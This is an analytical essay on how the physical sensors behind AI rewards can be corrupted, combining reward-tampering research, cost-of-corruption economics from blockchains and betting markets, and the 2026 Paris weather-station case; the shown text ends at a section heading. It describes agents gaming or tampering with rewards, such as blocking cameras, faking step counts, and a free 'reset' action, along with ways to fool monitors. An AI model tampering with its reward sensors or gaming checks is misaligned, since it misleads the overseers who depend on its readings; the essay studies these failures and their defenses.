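# The cost of corrupting the physical sensors behind AI rewards

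## Rewards that come from instruments

Some AI systems learn from instruments such as cameras, scales, thermometers and satellite-positioning receivers. Software turns the instrument's reading into a score, and training shifts the system toward behaviour that raises the score. People also use such readings to check a system's work afterwards or to monitor it for trouble. A false reading does damage in all these uses, and producing one may take a laboratory or only a strip of tape, depending on the instrument. Researchers in reinforcement learning, hardware security, control theory and blockchain engineering have each studied part of what it takes to falsify a reading, mostly without reference to the other fields.

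Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a number called its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a home robot that gains reward for moving a mug toward the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₘ, over an episode of *m* steps. The reward may be the only part of the procedure that carries information about what the designers wanted. If the robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, it gets as much reward for hiding things under the table as for tidying them away.

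### Why developers want measured rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the main case for rewarding agents by measurement in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Language models are usually trained by having a person rate the model's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and argue that it puts a ceiling on performance, because raters cannot reward a strategy whose merit they fail to see. An expert who judges a cake recipe on paper rewards what looks like a good recipe, whereas somebody who eats the cake can report how it turned out.

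Their alternative is the grounded reward, which comes from the environment. A health assistant would be rewarded based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a science agent working on global warming would be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide. Silver and Sutton name more than twenty quantities that could be used as rewards, including error rates and energy consumption. They also count the opinion of someone who eats the cake, because it reports a consequence. For discussing sensors, it is more useful to define a grounded reward more narrowly, as one computed from measurements of the world without a person judging the agent's output.

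Robotics already relies partly on rewards from instruments. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the robot's reward comes from a classifier that labels camera images as success or failure. To train the classifier, the developers controlled the robot by hand and pressed a button whenever it completed the task. For some tasks they added examples of false positives, images that could be mistaken for success.

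Silver and Sutton know that a single measured quantity makes a poor goal. They sketch a reward function that is a neural network. It would select and combine signals to suit what the user asked for, and the user's expressions of satisfaction or distress would correct it over time. A small amount of human feedback would steer a large amount of learning from measurements. They concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

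Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that the plan fails when a goal stated in words is turned into a sensor reading. "Steps taken" will in practice mean steps registered on a wearable tracker, and an agent could raise that number by taking the tracker from its owner and attaching it to a paint shaker. He argues that user feedback does not solve this, because once feedback counts toward reward, the agent can manipulate it too. Choosing cleverly among a hundred signals does not help either if an agent can exploit every combination of them.

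Much of Byrnes's essay concerns agents capable enough to plan around their own correction, and he accepts that the ordinary cycle of training, looking and fixing works well for now. The paint shaker example doesn't depend on agents becoming that capable. A shaken tracker produces a step count that looks real, so correction depends on somebody noticing the problem another way, such as by seeing that the user isn't wearing the tracker. Whether Silver and Sutton's remedy works in a given installation therefore depends on how easily someone can fake the reading and whether the person who gives feedback would find out.

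### From a parcel to a number

A hypothetical warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it puts in the right bin. A camera above the bin records the label, and a scale under the bin measures the added weight. Software awards the point if the label matches the order and the weight is close to the listed weight. The path from the parcel to the point is the measurement chain, and a false value can enter at any link.

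| Link | In the warehouse | How a false value enters |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | A parcel rests in the bin | Something else with the right label and weight rests there |
| Sensor | The camera responds to light, the scale to load | Something blocks the lens, or the scale drifts |
| Signal | Electronics turn the response into digits | Interference shifts the values |
| Transmission | A cable or radio link carries the digits | Someone substitutes another message |
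| Software | A program matches label and weight to the order | The program misclassifies a genuine image |
| Reward | The point enters training | Someone alters the point or the rule behind it |

The camera and the scale are separate only in the middle of this chain. A dummy parcel at the start produces acceptable readings on both, and a single fault in the program that receives their readings affects both.

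Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, make a similar classification for security, separating attacks on the environment, the sensors, the actuators that carry out the agent's commands, and the reward signal. Their example is a drone whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by satellite positioning. An adversary who spoofs the positioning signal corrupts the reward without altering the drone's software.

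### Tampering, failure and a badly chosen reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) divide tampering by an agent into two kinds. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the state of the world *S* produces an observation, *O* = *O*(*S*; Θᴼ), which produces the reward, *R* = *R*(*O*; Θᴿ). The parameter Θᴿ represents the reward function as implemented, usually a program on a nearby computer, and Θᴼ represents the relationship between the facts that matter to the task and the reading.

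Function tampering changes Θᴿ in a way the designers did not intend. One of the paper's hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes itself an update that always gives it the maximum reward. Input tampering pushes Θᴼ outside its intended range, so the unchanged function receives false information. In the paper's hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its position receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

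Much depends here on what "intended range" means. A robot that turns its head also changes how the scene maps onto the image, and Everitt and colleagues count that as permissible. Someone therefore has to decide how much variation to permit. The manufacturer's tolerance is a starting point for a scale, but the limit is much harder to set for a camera in a busy warehouse.

The paper also points out that engineers can query a reward function as often as they like, because its input is a string of bits. The step from scene to reading takes a state of the world as input, so to learn how a scale responds to odd loads, someone has to load it. The paper adds that an agent that also steers by its reward camera loses information when it corrupts the image, which partly discourages tampering. If the camera above the bin is used only to compute reward, the robot loses nothing by blinding it.

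Sensor failure can produce the same false reading as tampering without anyone causing it, as when dust settles on the lens or the scale drifts. Once an agent learns to trigger such a fault, it becomes a form of input tampering, even though the hardware weakness is the same. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a simulated environment that copies a motion-sensor fault found in real legged robots. In the simulation, the robot's reward jumps when it moves fast and hits the ground hard enough.

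An agent can exploit a badly chosen reward without any false sensor readings. Suppose the warehouse software rewards every correct placement and ignores removals. The robot can then lift a parcel out and put it back all day while the camera and scale report accurately. The best-known real example, which Dharna and colleagues retell, comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent's reward was the game score, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing. It scored on average 20 percent above human players without finishing the race. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as one variety of such gaming, but the remedies differ. The boat's circling calls for a better scoring rule rather than better sensors, but such a rule would not help with a blocked lens.

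### Who corrupts a reading, and what the reading is for

Everitt and colleagues are concerned with corruption by the agent itself, which doesn't require malice. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event increases the reward it observes. The robot is already next to the bin, and each attempt takes little more than time and wear.

An outside attacker, the party in Huang and Zhu's analysis, does not receive the agent's reward. The attacker wants the agent to learn a particular behaviour or to perform badly, and has to obtain access that the robot has from the start. The owner or operator of the measured site has different access and motives. For example, a warehouse firm that bills its client per correct placement has the keys and the maintenance schedule, and earns more when the recorded count is higher. It can also change what the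 instruments measure without touching the instruments themselves, which is source manipulation.

The effect of a false sensor reading depends on how the reading is used. A reading used as reward changes behaviour through repetition. A training run in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of camera-based robot rewards, took 5,040 attempts at the task, so a trick that worked in only a handful of them might have little effect on what the robot learns. In verification, someone uses the reading to decide whether a job is done or a payment is due, so one false value at the right moment is enough to cause a wrong decision. In monitoring, the reading is meant to raise an alarm, so whoever corrupts it wants it to look normal for as long as the problem lasts.

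The same scale can be used to train a robot, check its deliveries and trigger an alarm. One false weight then trains the robot wrongly, lets the delivery pass and fails to set off the alarm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task among its examples of reward hacking, and recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. This helps only if those metrics come from a different instrument.

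### A simulated hand and a physical arm

The most often cited case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a method, developed with DeepMind's safety team, for training agents whose goals are hard to write down. A person watches two short video clips of the agent and picks the better one, software fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent trains against that function. The method worked well on several tasks. A simulated figure, for example, learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. But a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The developers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

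People supplied the judgements here, so the reward was not grounded in the narrower sense. The camera worked perfectly, but the agent had found a hand position that led people to infer depth wrongly from a flat image. That position was evidently easier to learn than a grasp. The white lines made the misleading image harder to produce without changing the agent's training method, a small early example of a remedy that works by making corruption more difficult.

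A cleaner example of input tampering exists only in a toy environment. In *MONA* (2025), an agent on a grid earns a point for pushing a block into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. The agent can first push another block in front of the camera, which keeps the episode running and lets it collect more than one reward.

The nearest recent case on physical hardware comes from Luo and colleagues, who trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against a written instruction. They tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials before training with Robometer and in 24.2 percent afterwards. Its success rate also rose, from 10.8 to 17.5 percent, so a developer who watched only that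 figure would have seen an improvement. Policies trained on the simulator's record of task completion opened the wrong drawer in 10.0 percent of trials.

This happened because Robometer scored attempts on the wrong drawer almost as highly as successes. In simulation, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Most failures achieved little and scored low, so training turned some of them into successes and others into wrong-drawer attempts. The error arose in the software; nobody had corrupted a sensor, and the images were accurate. Such errors can produce more false successes than real ones. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, tested an older model, RoboReward, during online training, it reported 45 false successes and 6 real ones.

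A search of research preprints found no case from 2025 or 2026 in which a learning agent on a physical robot or industrial controller corrupted the sensor behind its own reward. The search did not cover news reports or company records. This is weak evidence that agents cannot do it. Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can arise when an agent optimises its reward in the same environment that computes it, most plainly when it learns during deployment. The policies on the real arm had learned in a simulator, so they could not discover anything about the real camera. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would learn from real instruments for months or years.

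## What the cost to corrupt a sensor means

The cost to corrupt a sensor is the least an attacker must expect to spend to cause a given false reading, for a given time, with a given chance of escaping detection. An agent that learns from real instruments for months has many chances to encounter a false reading, and an outsider or a site owner can try to cause one. Whether they succeed depends partly on this cost.

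It is a minimum because an attacker can choose between methods. Somebody who wants the warehouse scale to register a missing parcel could put something else on it, substitute a message on the cable or pay the technician who calibrates it, and will presumably take whichever costs least. In symbols,

*C* = min *c*(*r*), taken over every route *r* that produces the stated reading,

where *c*(*r*) is the expected bill for route *r*. The routes run through the whole measurement chain, so a tamper-resistant scale does nothing for *C* if the cheapest route was always the cable.

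### What to settle before quoting a figure

An estimate that a thermometer would cost $5,000 to corrupt is almost useless to a buyer unless it comes with the size and duration of the error, the chance of detection, the access the attacker starts with, and a date.

A description of the error's size has to include how exact the error must be. An attacker who needs a weight reading above two kilograms has an easier job than one who needs a reading within five grams of the listed value.

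The cost to corrupt a sensor can change completely depending on how long the corruption must last, and finance has unusually good data on this. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a contract on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The contract paid one dollar if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After Polymarket launched it in February 2026, net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the price movement then reversed within seconds, as you would expect if traders were pushing the price to win their bets.

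In August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the result by only a sixth as much. The accounts that Dai and colleagues classed as manipulators had made $7.4 million in suspect windows during the 79 days before the change, but made $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Accounts picked out for their winnings would probably do worse later anyway, but the burst of orders also largely disappeared.

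An attacker who wants a single payment can accept a higher chance of detection than one who has a leak to hide. An outsider also has to pay for access that the robot and the owner already have. A cost figure needs a date because equipment gets cheaper, a published attack saves the next attacker the research, and a repair can block the cheapest attack.

### What goes into the bill

The expected cost is the sum of equipment, labour, skill (the attacker's own training or a specialist's fee), access and the expected penalty, minus the value of anything the attacker can reuse or sell. The table shows this cost for one method, using a dummy parcel, for an outsider and for the firm that runs the warehouse. Each attacker wants one false placement, and there is a 10 percent chance that the client notices. All the amounts are invented.

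| Part of the bill | Outsider | Warehouse firm |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $50 | $50 |
| Labour | $400 | $100 |
| Skill | $500 | $0 |
| Access | $3,000 | $0 |
| Expected penalty | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Value left over | −$50 | −$50 |
| Total | $4,900 | $3,100 |

The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. The client traces the tampering to the outsider in half the cases it notices, so the outsider faces a 5 percent chance of a $20,000 fine. The firm has nobody else to blame, so it faces a 10 percent chance of losing a $30,000 contract. If the client would never cancel the contract, the firm's cost to corrupt would fall to $100. If the outsider could get the same reading by bribing a technician for $1,500 in total, the outsider's cost to corrupt would be no more than $1,500, regardless of the price of the dummy parcel.

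Reusing an attack matters most when the attacker needs many false readings. If an attack costs a fixed amount *F* to develop and a further *m* each time it is used, *n* false readings cost *F* + *nm*, or *F*/*n* + *m* each. The drawer-opening robot in the previous section trained on 5,040 attempts. If *F* is $5,000, it comes to about a dollar per attempt, so *m* may matter more than *F*.

People who buy sensors usually have other figures, but none of them can replace the cost to corrupt. Reliability describes how often an instrument goes wrong without tampering. A thermometer that drifts by only a tenth of a degree in ten years still reports the temperature of the air that reaches it, even if someone has heated that air. The probability of detection affects the attacker's cost, but a false reading that everybody notices and nobody acts on may cost the attacker very little. The defender's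 spending can miss the cheapest method of attack, since a firm can pay $50,000 for sealed cameras and leave the software open, or raise the attacker's cost considerably with a padlock. Damage is what the victim loses, which can be far more or less than the attacker spends.

### Why a known attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a researcher shows that the dummy parcel works and costs $4,900. Then *C* is at most $4,900, because the minimum cost over all routes can't exceed the cost of any one route. It could still be $4,000 or $40. Only a cheaper demonstration would reduce this upper bound. A failed attack doesn't set a lower bound, since it shows only that one team didn't find a way in with its budget.

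The price of a demonstrated attack is an upper bound on the cost of corrupting a sensor only under the conditions of the demonstration. An attack on a laboratory bench, with the sensor's cover off and nobody watching, doesn't bound the cost in a busy warehouse. If the researcher's price covers parts but not several months of expert work, it understates the cost of the attack and may not be an upper bound. If a repair blocks the attack, the next cheapest known attack sets the bound.

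A lower bound on the cost of corrupting a sensor needs an argument that covers every method, including those nobody has thought of. Designers of digital protocols can sometimes give one because they decide in advance which actions will succeed. This is harder for a physical sensor such as a thermometer, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to warm it.

### Setting the cost against the profit

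A cost of $4,900 may be plenty for a scale that guards a $20 parcel and far too little for one that weighs gold. The usual way to decide comes from the study of proof-of-stake blockchains. These are shared ledgers kept by parties called validators, who each deposit money, their stake, and vote on new entries. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, define the cost of corruption as the minimum that any adversary must pay or lose in a successful attack. The profit from corruption is the maximum that an adversary can extract. They call the system economically safe if

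cost of corruption > profit from corruption.

An attack is sure to be unprofitable if a lower bound on its cost exceeds an upper bound on its profit. Deb and colleagues define cost and profit broadly. The cost includes bribes and penalties, and the profit includes winnings from side bets on the consequences of the attack. The adversary may be one validator, a group, or an outsider who pays bribes.

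Their calculation of the cost also explains why a penalty has to fall on the culprit personally. Suppose an attack needs a third of the *N* validators, and a successful one would make the blockchain's currency worthless. An outsider can bribe that third for less than its total stake, because each validator loses its stake *S* in a successful attack whether or not it took part. The outsider promises each validator that joins a payment *B*₁, slightly above the ordinary reward *R*, if the attack fails, and a tiny payment *B*₂ if it succeeds.

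| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Validator refuses the bribe | *S* + *R* | 0 |
| Validator accepts the bribe | *S* + *B*₁ | *B*₂ |

Accepting pays better in both columns. If enough validators accept, the attack succeeds and the outsider owes only (*N*/3)*B*₂, which can be close to nothing. Many blockchains respond with slashing, the destruction of the stake of validators who provably broke the rules. Validators who accept then lose *S*, so the cost of the attack rises to (*N*/3)*S*, a third of the total stake.

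The same reasoning applies to sensors. If a scandal would make everyone stop trusting a weather station, the attacker bears only a small share of that loss, so the prospect adds little to the cost of an attack. A sensor's operator could post a stake as validators do, but somebody would have to prove that a reading was false, which is harder than proving that a validator signed two conflicting entries.

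Estimating the profit takes just as much care. In June 2023 the Ethereum blockchain held about $410 billion in assets and $33 billion in stake. Deb and colleagues argue that an attacker could reach only a small part of those assets, because other participants would reject an entry that simply handed over other people's money. Comparing the full $410 billion with $11 billion, a third of the stake, would therefore greatly overstate the profit. An attack mainly threatens transactions in which somebody gives up something outside the blockchain, such as dollars, before a conflicting version of the ledger appears.

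Comparing totals can also make a market look too safe, because a manipulator has to move the price only for a moment. In the median five-minute window that Dai and colleagues studied, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket, against $3.15 million of trade on Binance, the market a manipulator would have to move. They still attribute $8.2 million of gains over two months to 821 accounts, which they identified by their profits and not by direct evidence of intent. The extra orders were heaviest when the bet was close to even.

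The available evidence on a sensor usually gives an upper bound on the cost of corrupting it, from a known attack, and a lower bound on the profit, from known winnings. If the known winnings exceed the known cost, corruption is profitable. Otherwise, it may still be profitable, because there may be a cheaper attack or a bigger prize. Published figures of this kind can therefore show that a sensor is unsafe for some purpose, but not that it is safe.

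The inequality also assumes that the attacker has one target. If a method has a fixed cost of $10,000 plus $500 per sensor, and each false reading earns $2,000, attacking one sensor loses $8,500. The attack becomes profitable at seven sensors, and at ten the attacker has spent $15,000 to earn $20,000. Each owner could correctly report that attacking their sensor alone would lose money, even though attacking all ten would be profitable.

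### Two warm evenings in Paris

Météo-France, the French state forecaster, runs an automated weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Pilots and air traffic controllers use its readings, and until April 2026 Polymarket also used them to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. According to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), such markets usually divide the possible temperatures into seven to eleven ranges. A share in the winning range pays one dollar, and shares in the others pay nothing. Traders can also bet against a range.

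The temperature reading jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump set the highest reading of its day. On April 15, the reading had fallen from 18.8°C in the late afternoon to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity dropped abruptly. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found no such spike at any other station in the area, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

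One trader bet $119 on the April 15 temperature and made a $21,398 profit. This appears to be the bet Insurance Journal describes, that 18°C would not be the day's high. Each winning share paid a dollar, and the trader bought them for about half a cent on average, so other traders thought the bet had almost no chance of winning. NPR reported that the stake was 20 times the trader's usual one, and the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

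DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* also reports that one trader won nearly $14,000 on a $735 bet on April 6 and another $2,200 the same day, and that another turned $500 into more than $3,000 on April 15. With the $21,398, these winnings total about $40,000. The true total is uncertain, and *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) puts one trader's profit on April 6 at almost €30,000. The contracts for the two days drew roughly $1.4 million in bets combined, and each drew more than double the usual volume for Paris that month. The $1.4 million includes bets by ordinary traders, so it doesn't measure the winnings or the extent of any manipulation.

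Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. DL News reported that the agency's statement cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" but did not say what they were. The complaint did not officially connect the tampering with Polymarket, according to The Connexion's *Are French weather forecasts being manipulated as part of a betting scam?* (2026). On April 19 Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget airport. It did not cancel the two contracts or refund the losers, Mealha notes.

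The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from ANJ, the French gambling regulator. The notice says only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". Claims Journal (2026), citing Météo-France, reported that the investigation was still under way at the end of August. A search of later news found no report of an arrest.

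The public record establishes two isolated jumps, some very profitable bets and a formal complaint, but not who caused the jumps, how they did it, or whether any of the winning traders was involved. The popular story that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer is speculation from weather enthusiasts on an online forum. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* reports that nobody has confirmed the exact cause.

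The $119 was the price of the bet, not the cost of corrupting the thermometer, and the 180-fold return doesn't show how the cost of tampering compared with the gain. If the hairdryer guess is right, the equipment cost tens of dollars, and access and the risk of prosecution made up most of the cost. The Connexion quotes the meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who had reported the odd readings to Météo-France, as suggesting that the person understood the sensors well. If so, the cost also includes skill. Nobody has shown that the trader caused the April 15 jump or judged the risks sensibly, but if both are true, the trader's cost, including the expected penalty, must have been below roughly $21,000.

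Some of the factors that affect the cost of corrupting the sensor are clear even without knowing the culprit. The bets settled on the day's maximum, so a brief false reading was enough. A reading 5°C too high for 12 minutes would raise a 24-hour average by only about 0.04°C. Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, quickly flagged the first jump to Météo-France, but bets were still being settled on the same station's readings nine days later, and the winners kept their money both times. The gambling regulator also found that Polymarket had no system to verify the identity of its French and European users, which makes a culprit harder to trace and so lowers the expected penalty.

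Météo-France, which owns the station, could not have known how hard it was to bound the gain from corrupting it. It runs the thermometer but has no role in the betting, so it had no say in how much money depended on a reading. Hallali noticed the April 15 jump because his firm certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, with policies that pay out automatically when set conditions are met. A single false temperature could in principle trigger an insurance payment and win a bet on the same day. Anyone estimating the profit from corrupting the station has to add up the stakes of everyone who relies on it, including people who never told its owner they use it.

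### An attacker who wants no money

IBTimes UK's *French Supermarket Hack* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers altered refrigeration controllers at French supermarkets, which delayed alarms, and hundreds of shops threw food away. The weak point was the controllers, not the thermometers. Whatever their motive, the attackers did not gain what the shops lost, because nobody can sell discarded food.

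Suppose a saboteur wants only to spoil the food. The saboteur makes no money, so even if silencing the alarm costs one dollar, the cost of corruption exceeds the profit and the freezer counts as safe under the inequality. Counting whatever the saboteur would pay to see the damage done as profit could repair the formula, but the shop can't observe that amount. It is limited only by the saboteur's budget and determination, whereas a bettor can't gain more than other people have wagered. The value of the food is a poor substitute, because someone with a grudge might spend $10,000 to spoil $500 worth.

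Deb and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious adversary may attack a blockchain at a loss. They propose insurance that uses the slashed stake to compensate the people harmed, so that honest users lose nothing. This could work for a supermarket, whose stock has a price, but a hospital freezer may hold tissue samples that no payment can replace. The hospital has good reason to make the freezer's alarm expensive to corrupt, but it has no profit figure to use in calculating how expensive it should be.

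## What tampering costs a learning agent, and what misleading one costs an outsider

A learning agent that tampers with a sensor loses the reward it could otherwise have earned in that time, plus any penalty subtracted from its reward. A $20,000 fine may deter a person from putting a dummy parcel in a warehouse bin, but it makes no difference to the robot that works there unless somebody subtracts it from the robot's reward.

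Suppose the robot earns one point per parcel, places 20 parcels an hour and needs 15 minutes to cover the camera. It loses five points in that time. There is also a 10 percent chance that a supervisor notices and switches the robot off for the rest of the shift, when it would have earned another 100 points, so the expected penalty is 10 points. Tampering raises the robot's expected total if the false readings then bring in more than 15 extra points compared with honest work.

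Slow tampering is also less attractive because most agents discount later rewards. They multiply a reward *k* steps away by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts as 0.37. But an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't calculate this in advance. It has to try tampering to find out how much reward it gives up, and it can misjudge the result.

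### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), model the problem with two rewards. Each state *s* of the world has a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*), which expresses what the designers want, and an observed reward *R̂*(*s*), which the agent receives. Both lie between 0 and 1. A corruption function *C* connects them:

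*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)).

In an uncorrupted state, *C*ₛ does not change the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, where *C*ₛ turns every true reward into 1. Regret measures an agent's failure as the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start.

Everitt and colleagues first prove that if any true reward can occur together with any corruption, then for every agent there is a possible world in which its regret is at least half of the worst regret any agent could have. The robot gets a high reward in the shower and perhaps another for baking cakes, and it cannot tell from experience which reward is false.

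Further assumptions make the problem easier. The designers guarantee that some states, such as the laboratory, are free of corruption, and at most *q* of the remaining states are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there indefinitely, and high true rewards are common. Even so, an agent that maximises observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/|*S*| per step, where |*S*| is the number of states. With 100 states that is 0.99, almost the maximum. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly, because it still can't find out which states are corrupt.

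In their simulation, an agent tampered for a small gain in observed reward. On a grid of tiles, the goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, while one corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs, a standard learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.0092. To tamper, the agent only had to walk to the corrupt tile. That tile gave just 0.1 more observed reward per step than a goal, so a penalty slightly above 0.1 per step would have made the goals the better choice for an agent that calculates correctly.

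One remedy is to have the agent pursue the highest reward less aggressively, without making tampering any harder. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states with high observed rewards. In the same simulation, its average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold for a high reward, although results varied widely between runs. The method works when corrupt states are rare compared with good ones.

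Letting the agent learn about a state from other states can help more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state's high reading. With richer data, the robot could also learn about the shower by asking a person in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent using such reports can reduce its average regret to zero in the long run if every state is reported on by at least one state guaranteed to be safe, or by more than 2*q* states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward.

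Their smallest example has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. From each state, the agent receives the same report, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Both states would have to be corrupt for this report to be false, so the agent can trust it. An ordinary learner receives information about each state only from that state, so it can rule out just one of the four possible combinations of rewards.

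Both remedies depend on *q*, and a designer can guarantee a small *q* only if most states are hard to corrupt. The majority vote also assumes that corruption affects the place from which the agent observes, as when a sensor is short-circuited. A dummy parcel violates this assumption because it would mislead every honest observer who looked into the bin.

### Charging an agent for tampering

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, attached an explicit penalty to tampering. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent on a small simulated grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is at most 1 and shrinks the longer the agent takes.

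The agent also earns a second reward, modelled on the relief of hunger. It has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little with every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's drive *D* is the sum of the squares of its needs, and it earns the amount by which the drive falls at each step. Over an episode of *T* steps, everything but the first and last terms cancels:

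(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ ≤ *D*₀, with *t* = *T*.

Since *D*₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, the agent can never earn more than 0.75 this way. When a need grows back, the agent loses as much reward as it later gains by relieving that need. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards like this because the bound weakens the incentive for extreme behaviour.

Metoyer then gave some agents a reset action that sets all three needs to zero. This is input tampering because the needs are the inputs to the reward formula. Using the reset at the start of an episode gives the agent the full reward of 0.75 at once.

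With the reset action available, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs. Without it, they solved the task in 71 of 80 runs with the same random seeds. In all nine failed runs without the reset, the agent kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which exploits a badly chosen reward but involves no tampering. In a second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

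The size of the collapse is surprising because, even with the reset available, agents could get more reward by reaching the goal. An episode that never reaches the goal yields at most 0.75. In each of the 200 DoorKey layouts Metoyer checked, a route that used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal yielded at least 1.46. The trained agents got about 0.7. They behaved almost at random, picking up the key in most episodes but opening the door in only 14 to 17 percent of them.

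The next experiment subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward each time it pressed reset. Metoyer ran it on DoorKey at a single rate of need growth, with 20 runs at each penalty size.

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing reset | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
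| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

Agents without the reset action also solved all 20 runs, and learned faster than agents penalized 0.1 for each press. With that penalty, 7 of the 20 still pressed reset at least once per episode on average, but they reached the goal.

Metoyer also calculated what a perfect agent would do on a seven-by-five grid, which is small enough to solve exactly. The agent would stop pressing reset once the penalty exceeded 0.0114. This threshold is low because a perfect agent relieves those needs anyway when it picks up the key and opens the door on its way to the goal, so the reset mainly relieves them sooner. With no penalty, tampering raised the perfect agent's total by only 0.012. The calculation leaves out the need for new views, so the threshold in the real task may be higher.

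Metoyer tested no price between 0.01 and 0.1, so the learning agents could have recovered at almost the same price as the perfect agent or needed one nearly nine times as high.

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, a perfect agent would have pressed once per episode and lost 0.01. The learning agents pressed about 27 times and lost about 0.27, for a reward that could never exceed 0.75. With a penalty of 0.1, they would have lost 2.7 for the same 27 presses, which may be why that penalty was enough to deter them.

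Metoyer offers an untested explanation for the learners' failure. An agent that acts at random presses reset about once every seven steps, which probably keeps its needs low enough to collect most of the 0.75. The agent can then learn mostly just when to press from the second reward. Those small, frequent rewards may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this explanation. In 79 of the 80 runs with the free reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early on. It had partly learned the task in only 7 of the 77 runs in which it later failed.

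Metoyer recorded predictions before each round and got this one wrong, expecting only 3 of 20 runs to succeed at a price of 0.1. Metoyer made that prediction with the exact solution for the small grid and the results of earlier rounds, so an estimate made with less information deserves even less confidence.

The designer set the penalty in this experiment, and the simulator applied it on every press. Engineers can't set a penalty so directly for tampering with a physical sensor. To penalize a robot for covering its camera, they need another device to detect that the camera is covered, and the software can then simply discard the reading. They can, however, make tampering slower or more likely to fail. For an agent with γ = 0.99, waiting 11 steps longer for a reward of 1 lowers the discounted return by about as much as a penalty of 0.1, so a camera housing that takes longer to open does penalize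 tampering. Metoyer's results don't show whether a delay works as well as a penalty, and they come from one learning algorithm.

### A cleaning robot with a rug

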